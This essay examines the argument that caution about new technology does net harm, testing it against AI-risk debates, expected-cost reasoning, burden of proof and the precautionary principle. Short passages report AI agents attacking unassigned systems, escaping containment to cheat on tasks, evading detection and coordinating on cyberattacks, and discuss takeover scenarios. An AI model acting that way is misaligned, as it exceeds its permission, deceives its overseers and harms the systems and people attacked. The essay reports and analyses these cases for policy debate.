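# The argument that caution about new technology does more harm than good, and its use in debates about AI risk

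## The argument and its premises

The anti-caution argument is the claim that caution about new technologies in general causes more harm than it prevents. People have made it about medicines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and today they make it mostly about artificial intelligence. Caution here means any action that slows, limits or attaches conditions to a technology because the technology might do harm. Examples include bans, mandatory trials and a company's decision to hold a product back. People who make the argument usually grant that some technologies are dangerous, but they object that the harm caution does outweighs the protection it gives, and that hardly anyone adds up that harm.

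An exchange from the autumn of 2026 contains most parts of the argument. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow improvements in their models' capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which could carry progress past the point where anyone understands or controls the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown.

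Mika Newton (2026) responded in November with *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, which asked what would happen to patients during a slowdown. Newton, who runs a company that assembles medical records, began with a Johns Hopkins estimate that diagnostic error kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. AI tools already help. In five hospitals that used an AI warning system for sepsis, mortality was 18.7% lower among flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 29% more cancers with no more false alarms. Newton wrote that the case for a slowdown has no comparable evidence, and that a thought experiment should not outrank a randomized trial.

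Others had given the same answer before, most starkly the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in a 2023 manifesto, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The longer extract in TechRadar shows that he had car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire in mind, and that he called deaths that AI would have prevented had it existed "a form of murder".

Without the rhetoric, the argument runs as follows.

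1. Caution has costs: it delays or prevents good that a technology would have done.
2. People undercount those costs, because nobody sees the victims.
3. The harms that caution guards against seldom arrive.
4. So caution does net harm.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, including the people who call for caution. The disagreement is over how much is lost by going slower and what is gained. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before a cure came, expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also supports a slower pace. In ABC News' survey of the industry's positions, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he grants that safety measures "have significant costs" but says pacing is "well worth this cost".

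Premise 2 concerns forgone benefits, the good a technology would have done if caution had not delayed or restricted it. A patient injured by a faulty device can be identified and can sue, but when a patient dies because a hospital never installed a sepsis alarm, the death looks like any other sepsis death, and the family has no reason to connect it with a policy. Newton adds that the people who ask for a slowdown would not be the ones harmed by it. All this makes people likely to undercount forgone benefits, though it is unclear by how much, and they can overcount them too. The 795,000 figure counts victims of diagnostic error, but a slowdown would be responsible only for those whom AI would otherwise have spared. That smaller number is the slowdown's counterfactual harm, meaning the harm that would not have happened without it.

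Premise 3 is most persuasive when the feared harm is speculative, meaning that it has not yet occurred and its probability cannot be estimated from past frequencies. AI escaping human control on a large scale is such a harm. Newton's contrast between harms that "might arrive someday" and harms "we can count today" rests on this premise. The contrast is less sharp than it seems, because today's deaths from diagnostic error can be counted, but how many of them the next generation of AI would prevent is a forecast, as is the probability of catastrophe.

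### Caution and worry, local and general

Two distinctions keep the argument from sliding between claims that need different evidence.

One distinction is between caution and worry. Worry is believing, feeling or saying that a technology might do harm, whether or not anyone acts on it. Either can exist without the other. The 1,386 signatories expressed a worry, but their signatures alone slowed nothing, and a hospital may follow a testing rule for decades after everyone there has stopped being afraid. Caution and worry also do different kinds of harm. Caution means forgoing benefits, while worry takes up attention, lowers morale or leads people into rash acts. When the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that false alarms about catastrophe "can themselves be catastrophic", he is criticizing worry. So is Reed Albergotti (2026) in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, when he warns that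 people who blindly believe predictions of AI doom will miss real risks such as economic upheaval. Either criticism could be right even if every safety rule had done more good than harm.

The other distinction is between the local claim that a particular rule does more harm than good and the general claim that caution does. Most of Newton's evidence is local. It shows that particular medical tools do good, and so that a policy that took them away would do harm. US regulators have authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use AI, and Newton says that none of them resembles the runaway intelligence in the headlines. Newton adds that if advocates of a slowdown mean only the most advanced general models, they should say so and write an exemption for medicine. Amodei's proposal does concern those models, and it would not halt technical progress even there. Fortune had raised a similar point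 with Andreessen three years earlier, asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI in science and medicine to slow down.

So the two sides may not disagree at all about the stroke detectors and the mammograms. Slowing advanced models, as Amodei wants to do, would still cause real harm, because the cures he hopes for would presumably come from those models. But randomised trials of existing screening software do not measure that harm.

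*Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reprints a passage in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. They felt sure that they were saving the world and seem never to have doubted it. Aaronson takes this as a reason to be less than maximally hostile to AI development. One example is enough to support that modest conclusion, because it shows that sincere and confident people have been wrong in this way before. Concluding that caution does net harm in general would require many more cases and a way of adding them up.

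### The expected-cost test

For a single precaution there is a standard way to do the sum. Let *p* be the probability that the harm comes if nobody takes the precaution, *H* the size of the harm, *e* the effectiveness of the precaution (the share of the expected harm that it removes), and *C* its cost in the same unit as *H*. The precaution pays when

*e* × *p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of killing a million people, and a rule would halve the expected deaths. The rule would then save 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 expected lives. It is worth having if delaying the technology's benefits causes 3,000 deaths, but not if the delay causes 8,000. This judgment does not depend on the actual outcome, and there is a 99% chance that the disaster would not happen even without the rule.

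If AI tools would spare 1% of the victims of diagnostic error, and a rule kept all those tools out of American hospitals for one year, about 8,000 more people would die or become disabled. The 1% is invented, but anyone who claims that delay causes deaths has to supply that figure, along with the length of the delay. Newton's article gives only the baseline number of victims.

The test also shows that the conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Premises 1 and 2 are about *C* and premise 3 is about *p*, but none of them concerns *H* or *e*. Caution against an unlikely harm can still be worthwhile if the harm is large enough. If the chance of harm is one in 10,000, a half-effective precaution against the loss of a million lives saves 50 lives in expectation, and the same precaution against the death of all eight billion people alive saves 400,000. The argument therefore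 needs a further premise, that the rare harms are too small, or caution too ineffective against them, for the benefits of caution to make up for the losses it causes when nothing was going to go wrong.

Effectiveness deserves more attention than it gets, because much of the dispute over AI depends on it. Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, and researchers could learn little about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that year. In the test's terms, *e* was then close to zero, and in 2026 Amodei argues that it no longer is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with fixed odds, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If the odds were fixed, *e* would be zero and every precaution would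 be a pure loss. The value of *e* could even be negative, because a precaution that hands a dangerous technology to less careful people adds to the expected harm. Amodei concedes that declining to build AI may simply leave it to authoritarian powers.

### False alarms and missed dangers

Whoever decides about a precaution does so before knowing whether the danger is real, which gives four possible outcomes.

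| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution** | Caution prevents or reduces the harm, at a cost | False alarm: the cost buys nothing |
| **No caution** | Missed danger: the harm comes in full | The benefits arrive on time |

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) uses statistical terms for two mistakes. Wrongly blocking an innovation is a type-I error, or false alarm, and wrongly allowing one is a type-II error, or missed danger. The right policy depends on the ratio of their expected losses.

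This is equivalent to the expected-cost test. With probability 1 − *p*, the danger is not real and caution wastes *C*. With probability *p*, the danger is real and the loss from going without caution is *eH* − *C*, the harm caution would have averted minus the loss it would have caused. Caution is better when (1 − *p*)*C* is smaller than *p*(*eH* − *C*), which rearranges to the inequality above. In the running example, if caution leads to 3,000 deaths, the expected loss is 2,970 lives from a false alarm and 4,970 from a missed danger. The ratio is 0.6, so caution is better. If caution leads to 8,000 deaths, the ratio is 1.6, so caution is worse.

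Kaivanto's model adds to the basic test a middle range of ratios in which the best policy is to delay a verdict and monitor. This range exists when the available science can partly distinguish dangerous innovations from safe ones. The dividing line is a ratio of exactly one only when the science cannot distinguish them at all.

People who disagree about AI often use the same table but assign different losses to its outcomes. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of over-regulating AI "minuscule" beside those of under-regulating it. In a 2019 paper for a US think tank, which Kaivanto discusses, Castro and McLaughlin wrote that "speculative concerns" should not hold back concrete benefits. They give a possible danger almost no weight until someone has shown that it is real, and Kaivanto regards their position as the mirror image of the most extreme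 rules of precaution.

The table also shows why the record is hard to interpret. A precaution that worked looks the same afterwards as one taken against a false alarm, because no disaster followed in either case. Anyone who supports premise 3 by counting disasters that never happened will count some successes of caution as evidence against caution.

### Three readings of "systematically"

The general claim is that caution systematically does net harm, and "systematically" can mean at least three things. The majority reading is that caution does more harm than good in most cases. The total reading is that its harms exceed its benefits across all cases combined. The predictive reading is that past cases give good reason to expect caution to do net harm in the next one.

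One of these readings can be true while another is false. Suppose that in 99 of 100 cases the alarm was false and caution did 1 unit of harm, while in the remaining case the alarm was true and caution did 1,000 units of net good. The majority reading is then true, but the total reading is false because caution did 901 more units of good than harm overall. If instead 99 precautions each did 1 unit of net good and a single disastrous ban did 1,000 units of net harm, the majority reading would be false and the total reading true. Opponents of caution who focus on one enormous mistake, as some do with nuclear power, need the total reading. Those who list many groundless scares have evidence for the majority reading, but often write as though it established the other two.

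The predictive reading depends on what the next case is like. If it is a random draw from the first set of 100, caution has a 99% chance of being wasted but is still worth about 9 units on average. If it clearly resembles the 99 in which caution was wasted, being cautious again is a small loss. If its stakes are larger than any in the record, the average cannot be used to predict the value of caution. The record may also be too short to contain the case that matters. If one alarm in 100 is true and the cases are independent, 99 alarms in a row will all be false about 37% of the time. Someone looking back over such a run would find all three readings confirmed, but would be wrong about the next case if the rare true alarm is worth 1,000 units.

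The argument has four main versions. The first holds that precaution defeats itself. The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to withhold protection against serious harm. Critics reply that protective measures carry uncertain dangers of their own, so the principle would forbid them too. The second version counts the deaths that delay causes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has extended that count to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, where lives are at stake whether or not development waits. The third points to past warnings that proved wrong. Alexander, in an essay on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), likens this inference to that of a patient who survives ever larger doses of a drug until one is fatal. The fourth holds that worry itself does harm by distracting people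 from real dangers, draining their will to act, or provoking the event they fear.

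## What makes a harm speculative, and who has to prove it

Opponents of caution often describe the harms they want to discount as speculative. People use the word for a harm with no precedent or past frequencies to go by, one with no known mechanism, or one that is merely improbable. Whether a speculative harm deserves less weight depends on which of these descriptions fits it.

### Four meanings of "speculative"

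Four feared events show how the meanings come apart.

| | Has it happened? | Known mechanism? | Usable probability? | Improbable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serious injury in a drug's first human trial** | Not with this drug | Often only in part | Roughly, from earlier trials of other drugs | Usually |
| **Impact of a large asteroid** | Yes, but long before humans | Yes | Yes, from craters and telescope surveys | Yes, in any one century |
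| **Particle-collider disaster** | No | Only hypothetical ones | An upper limit, from cosmic rays | Yes |
| **AI takeover** | No, though smaller losses of control have | In part | Disputed | Disputed |

The lack of a precedent is weak evidence of safety when the harm has had no chance to occur. A drug entering its first human trial has never injured a patient, because no patient has taken it, and regulators still require animal tests and low starting doses. The lack of a precedent is strong evidence when the harm has had many chances to occur. Pinker recalls a 2003 book in which the astrophysicist Martin Rees warned that a collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. But cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies than colliders reach for billions of years without destroying either.

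AI takeover resembles the drug more than the collider. No AI has seized power from humans, but no AI has yet been clearly capable of it, so the lack of a takeover so far is weak evidence of safety. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, 2026) also describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and worked together towards goals nobody had set, such as cyberattacks. These incidents were not takeovers, but they show some of the behaviour that a takeover would require.

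A missing mechanism is a better reason for doubt, at least in a field that scientists understand well enough to expect to find one. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) calls most scenarios of AI doom "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into raw material for paperclips. But refuting one scenario does not refute the rest. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) relies on a simpler one, in which each generation of models is more intelligent than the last and nobody has a compelling argument that progress will stop just short of human level. That supports the claim that superhuman AI will arrive, but predicting a takeover requires a further argument about what goals such an AI would have and whether anyone could stop it.

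An unlikely harm should count for less, but only in proportion to its probability. The expected-cost test already multiplies the harm by its probability, so anyone who then ignores the result because the harm is "speculative" has discounted it twice. An unlikely harm can still be worth guarding against. Pinker, for example, writes approvingly of tracking asteroids and deflecting dangerous ones, even though a large impact is very unlikely in any given century.

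### Probabilities that nobody can check

Most of the argument about AI is over harms to which nobody can attach a usable probability. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Jake Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Journalists still treat such figures as expert estimates. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, Valentine (2026) agrees that they easily mislead the public, because the probabilities people usually meet, in weather forecasts or before surgery, come from an established procedure. A client would be angry if a financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin and later admitted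 to guessing.

Some people who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe concede that they have no reliable way to do so. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more rigorous by having forecasters define an event precisely, set a deadline and wait. This method fails for human extinction because nobody would be left to check the forecast. Harford describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters instead estimate the chances of AI disasters of different sizes, ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn from them about the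 larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

It is unclear how far to trust those figures. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but researchers do not yet know how quickly the forecasters' accuracy falls on unusual questions, and questions about unprecedented catastrophes are among the most unusual.

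Gold may be right that experts should not announce figures they cannot back up, but legislators still have to decide whether to adopt a rule, even if no one names a probability. The rule that halves the expected deaths from a possible million-death disaster but causes 3,000 deaths through delay saves as many expected lives as it loses when the probability of disaster is 3,000 ÷ 500,000, or 0.6%. Anyone who judges the rule by expected lives is therefore acting as if the probability were higher than 0.6% if they support it, or lower if they reject it.

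### The case for making critics prove it

One way to decide without a number is to give one side the burden of proof. Thierer (2022), a policy analyst, argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that the law should permit new uses of AI by default and deal with harms afterwards, through lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection. Thierer complains that the precautionary principle treats an innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". Under Thierer's default, critics who suggest that a system might do harm have to prove it, with an analysis that also weighs the benefits.

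Thierer's main reason is that people learn by trial and error. Engineers find out how a design fails by using it, so a rule that forbids use until the design is safe also prevents the experience that would have made it safer. Regulators also can't foresee every fault, so they will guard against some problems that never develop and miss others that nobody imagined.

This is persuasive for errors that people can survive and correct, which covers most of what software does wrong, but it has no force for an error that nobody survives. Thierer allows for such cases and would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Read literally, the "or" lets a catastrophic harm qualify without being probable, so AI takeover would qualify. But Thierer's own examples are autonomous weapons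 and some police profiling software. He would restrict the weapons because the danger is "abundantly clear", and this demand for proof excludes takeover.

Pinker objects to the estimates themselves. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for a rare event in a complex system is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He thinks these estimates tend to be too high, because people overrate dangers they can easily picture, and because commentators who spread alarm look serious while calmer ones look complacent.

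Both biases are good reasons to lower an estimate, but neither shows by how much. *enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that estimates differing by orders of magnitude are no reason to set a risk aside. It also suggests that Pinker was too confident in doubting that terrorists could engineer a fine-tuned germ, since a Canadian team had rebuilt the horsepox virus from scratch for $100,000.

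In *Fear Is Not an Argument*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable", whatever the credentials of the people who believe it. Many versions of the claim are vague, though Hubinger's names an outcome and a deadline. It is still hard to falsify, because if everyone is alive in 2036, that won't show whether a 10% forecast was right or wrong. Only a long series of such forecasts could show whether the forecaster is accurate.

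The steps on the way to catastrophe are easier to test. Many forecasts of explosive progress assume recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that possibility seriously and are measuring it. In their first trials, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The three researchers plan to repeat the trials as models improve. They also want society to invest more in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. That advice depends less on anyone's estimate of the probability of doom, because the same defences help against many failures.

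The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, and therefore which mistake people make more often. No experiment can settle who should carry it. If critics must prove danger, unclear cases go ahead and more harmful technologies are allowed. Requiring developers to prove safety stops those cases, but it also blocks more technologies that would have been harmless. A sensible rule would therefore vary with the stakes, and require less proof of danger where the harm would be permanent.

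### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee what AI will do, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. He called existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) "a distant possibility", but said the same of every other future anyone can imagine. He concluded from this uncertainty that "we should take the plunge".

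In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander (2023) reduces Cowen's argument to the claim that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. The conclusion does not follow from the premise. Alexander then looks for a better argument that Cowen might have had in mind, and tests three candidates on an imaginary case in which a hundred-mile-long alien starship is heading for Earth.

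Perhaps Cowen means that hardly anything kills all of humanity, so without strong evidence the estimate should stay near zero. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and people can choose whichever base rate for AI suits them. None of a hundred major inventions since the dawn of agriculture has killed everyone, but Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, and each time the predecessor died out. The analogy is loose, since no earlier species built its successor, but it would take an argument to show that AI belongs with the inventions instead, and Cowen cites the printing press and fire without giving one.

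Giving extinction a 1% chance because it is one of a hundred possibilities would let anyone lower the estimated risk from the alien starship by inventing more possibilities. It would also assign the same probability to aliens who want to study humanity and aliens whose religion obliges them to hand out gingerbread every 555 galactic years, though the second possibility is far more specific.

Another possibility is that a claim without proof counts as false. Alexander's counterexample is the start of the Covid pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. It did spread between people, but nobody had yet done the study, so there was no evidence either way.

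These answers succeed, but Alexander also says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. That cannot be right in general, because AI might exterminate humanity, enslave it or leave it alone, and giving each a 50% chance adds up to 150%. The rule has the same fault as counting scenarios, since the result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether a probability should be low or high. Alexander's own estimate at the time, a 33% chance of extinction, came from thinking about the question, and he asks Cowen to do the same and commit to a number.

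Cowen is still right that destroying is easier than creating, which makes a story of destruction easier to tell than one of gradual adjustment. Someone who reasons about AI for long enough may grow gloomier for that reason alone. This is a good reason to distrust a long chain of argument, but it does not justify going ahead with AI.

Some defenders of caution go further and argue that uncertainty about an enormous harm is itself a reason to act. Suppose someone finds it equally likely that the true chance of a disaster is one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The average is about one in 300, because the highest figure contributes nearly all of it. An expected-harm calculation should use that average. So a wide spread of estimates tends to make a risk count for more than the middle estimate suggests, if the highest estimate has a non-negligible chance of being right.

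Without the proviso, anyone could obtain any precaution by naming a large enough disaster. A critic can reasonably give the one-in-100 figure a weight of 1% instead of a third, which lowers the average to about one in 7,000. Pinker and Cowen in effect argue for this kind of cut, but neither says how large it should be.

### Why obscure risks stay worrying

Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, offers an explanation other than irrationality for why people who study existential risk worry most about the dangers they understand least.

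1. A few dangers look serious enough, on first hearing, to deserve something like a 10% credence that they are major risks, meaning that they would lead to an existential catastrophe by default.
2. If researchers could study such a danger until everything was clear, there would be about a 90% chance that they ended up less worried.
3. For some dangers, they can. Climate scientists have tested models, records of past changes in temperature, and precise concepts such as sea level.
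4. For others, they cannot. Researchers who study misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, have had to rely on abstract arguments, rough analogies and today's systems, which may differ greatly from later ones.
5. So worry about the well-understood dangers usually falls, while worry about the obscure ones stays near 10%.

In the 1960s and 1970s, serious people feared that overpopulation would soon bring catastrophe. Garfinkel thinks a newcomer might reasonably have given the idea a 10% chance of being right. Later evidence lowered that estimate. No comparable evidence about AI has come in, and people still worry about it.

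Much of this supports critics of caution. AI may rank near the top of the list because it is hard to analyse rather than because it is dangerous, and Garfinkel expects that better-informed people in future will probably think today's researchers worried too much. Toby Ord, a philosopher who takes the danger very seriously, calls the case for it "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book *The Precipice*.

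But the critics cannot use the argument to lower the 10%, because the estimate already includes the likely reassurance. A 90% chance of learning that the danger is negligible and a 10% chance of learning that it is real average out at 10%. Someone who worries less now because reassurance will probably come later counts that reassurance twice. Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines, each with a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays. A gambler can look up the first by its model number and will probably find that it is worthless. The second has no markings, so its chance stays at 10%. If the first proves worthless, the second is the better bet, even though it probably pays nothing either.

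Commenters on Garfinkel's post disputed his starting figure of 10%. One expected to dismiss about 99% of the things that first seem like huge threats. If dismissed threats still carry a 1% risk and the rest are certain to kill everyone, the initial credence should be no higher than 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1, or about 2%. Garfinkel replied that 10% applied only to the few most plausible threats, such as nuclear war, pandemics and misaligned AI, and that the collapse of honeybee populations, for example, deserved less than 1%. Another commenter would start near 50% for AI, arguing that any technology more powerful than humans is alarming before anyone works out the details. Because there is so little evidence to bring people's estimates closer, these different starting points explain much of the wide disagreement in their conclusions.

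Both sides should want research into whether a danger is real. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and would then kill 100,000 people, and that a precaution would halve that toll but cause 3,000 deaths through delay. Taking the precaution immediately would prevent 5,000 deaths in expectation, for a net gain of 2,000 lives. If research could first establish whether the danger is real, people would take the precaution only when they needed it, and the expected net gain would be 0.1 × (50,000 − 3,000), or 4,700 lives. The research would therefore save an expected 2,700 more lives by preventing deaths from unnecessary delay. It has to finish before the danger arrives, and that is much of the reason people give for wanting to slow AI down.

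### Speculative benefits

The forecast benefits of AI are speculative in most of the same ways. Existing tools have a record, and the breast-screening trial that Newton cites is strong medical evidence. But there is no track record from which to estimate the chance that a superintelligent system will cure most major diseases, and the explanation of how it would do so is incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues point out that even if drug discovery became faster, clinical trials would still take years. They want to know whether testing could become faster too, which research would have to establish.

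Enthusiasts seldom hold themselves to the standard of proof that they set for critics. An essay from a16z, Andreessen's investment firm, calls AI "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" and its development "a moral obligation", while describing public debate as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia". Thierer is more careful, but he too requires critics to prove their harms by risk analysis while requiring regulators to acknowledge benefits that never arrived. One of his examples is the nanotechnology that regulation supposedly prevented, which nobody has observed either. Cowen's argument has the same problem, because if no one can foresee the effects of AI, no one can foresee that going ahead will turn out well.

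Some asymmetry is defensible. Most past innovations have done more good than harm, so it is reasonable to expect the same of a new one before anybody has studied it. That record supports modest confidence in ordinary benefits from ordinary AI, but not in predictions that AI will cure most diseases within a decade, because no past invention has done anything like that.

The extreme hopes and the extreme fears also both assume that AI will become far more capable than people and change the world quickly. Someone who counts the loss of cures as a harm of delay has accepted that assumption, so they cannot dismiss takeover by calling such powerful AI science fiction. They need a separate reason to think that the powerful AI will be safe. Kapoor and colleagues are consistent because they doubt that superintelligence would overcome every institutional obstacle. They note that many AI executives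 and some of the industry's strongest critics believe it would.

### The burden of proof in law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to keep the means of shutting it down. These duties would have applied before anyone had shown that the models were dangerous. Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without enough evidence about what they could do or enough regard for where people would use them.

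A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

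The draft's text does not require that the harm has happened before, and it names loss of control as a ground for action, so it does not exclude AI takeover as too speculative. The obstacles for a speculative harm are the word "imminent" and the probability a court decides "risk" requires. A model with a 1% chance of killing a million people within the next five years has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, but a judge might well find the danger neither imminent nor likely enough. A model with a 60% chance of killing 51 people next week would plainly qualify, though its expected toll is about 31.

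Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic had defended its proposals as "sensible policies", but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company then promised changes.

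A burden of proof is also harder to meet without access to the evidence, and most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it. The draft partly makes up for this by having independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind the draft lists would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

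## Whether precaution defeats itself

Some advocates of caution want developers to prove that a technology is safe before anyone uses it. Critics reply that the same demand would rule out bans and safety rules, because these can also kill people and nobody can prove that they won't. The critics' usual target is the precautionary principle, which comes in many versions. Their objection defeats some versions but doesn't apply to others.

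### The versions of the principle

The precautionary principle began in German environmental policy in the 1970s and later spread through international law. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 1998, a meeting of scientists, lawyers, officials and activists in Wisconsin produced a more demanding text, the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*. The participants wanted precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even before scientists had fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

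In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes a stricter declaration, from a European conference called Seas at Risk, which would stop an activity whose worst case is serious if there were even a small doubt about its safety.

Each of these texts specifies a kind of harm, an amount of evidence and a response. Steel calls these three elements the "tripod" in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

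| | What harm? | How much evidence? | What response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rio Declaration** | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures |
| **Wingspread Statement** | Any threat to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, and make the proponent carry the burden of proof |
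| **Seas at Risk** | A serious worst case | A small doubt about safety | Stop the activity |

Weak versions, like the Rio text, only bar governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay. A government that accepts this can still decline to act because the measure costs too much or wouldn't work. Strong versions require action, and Sunstein interprets them as requiring regulation of anything that might endanger people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. He adds that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, but not much.

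Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle, calling them a truism that people sometimes need to hear. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any costly step against global warming until it was certain to be a problem. Scientific doubt, some of it spread by tobacco companies, also held back the campaign against smoking.

"Weak" and "strong" are rough labels, because a rule can be strict in one respect and lenient in another. California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, was strict in not waiting for proof of danger, but its demands were much milder than a ban. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the ranking altogether, arguing that the precautions navigators take have no common scale of strength.

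### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein's case against the strong principle can be set out in five steps.

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, even if the evidence is thin.
2. Allowing a new technology often carries such a risk.
3. Regulating the technology carries such a risk as well.
4. So does every compromise between the two.
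5. The principle therefore forbids every option, and nobody can use it to choose.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Regulation can deprive people of something that would have saved them, such as a new drug. It can push them towards a substitute with dangers of its own, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. It also costs money, and people who have less money tend to die younger.

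The last of these is the least obvious, and Sunstein illustrates it with the Clinton administration's proposal to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Estimates of the lives this would save ranged from 5 to 112 a year, and it would cost over $200 million a year. Estimates in the economic literature include one death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending and one for every $15 million. At those rates, spending $200 million would itself cause between about 13 and 28 deaths a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also feared that the expense would force some local water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig wells in areas where the water can contain 700 parts per billion of arsenic.

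Economists dispute whether regulatory spending causes deaths, and Sunstein does not vouch for either figure. His argument doesn't require him to, because a principle that applies to speculative harms must also apply to the possible deaths from regulatory spending.

A defender could try to block step 3 by saying that the principle was meant only for technologies, not for the side effects of regulation. Steel, who wants to rescue the principle, considers several such arguments and thinks they fail. One is that a precaution is always against some particular danger. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. But someone deciding whether surgeons in general should do this has no good reason to ignore resistance. Another argument appeals to the common belief that doing harm is worse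 than failing to prevent it. That belief is little help to a regulator, because a government that imposes a rule does harm if the rule causes deaths. Requiring better evidence before the principle applies is not enough either, since the evidence against the precaution may be just as good.

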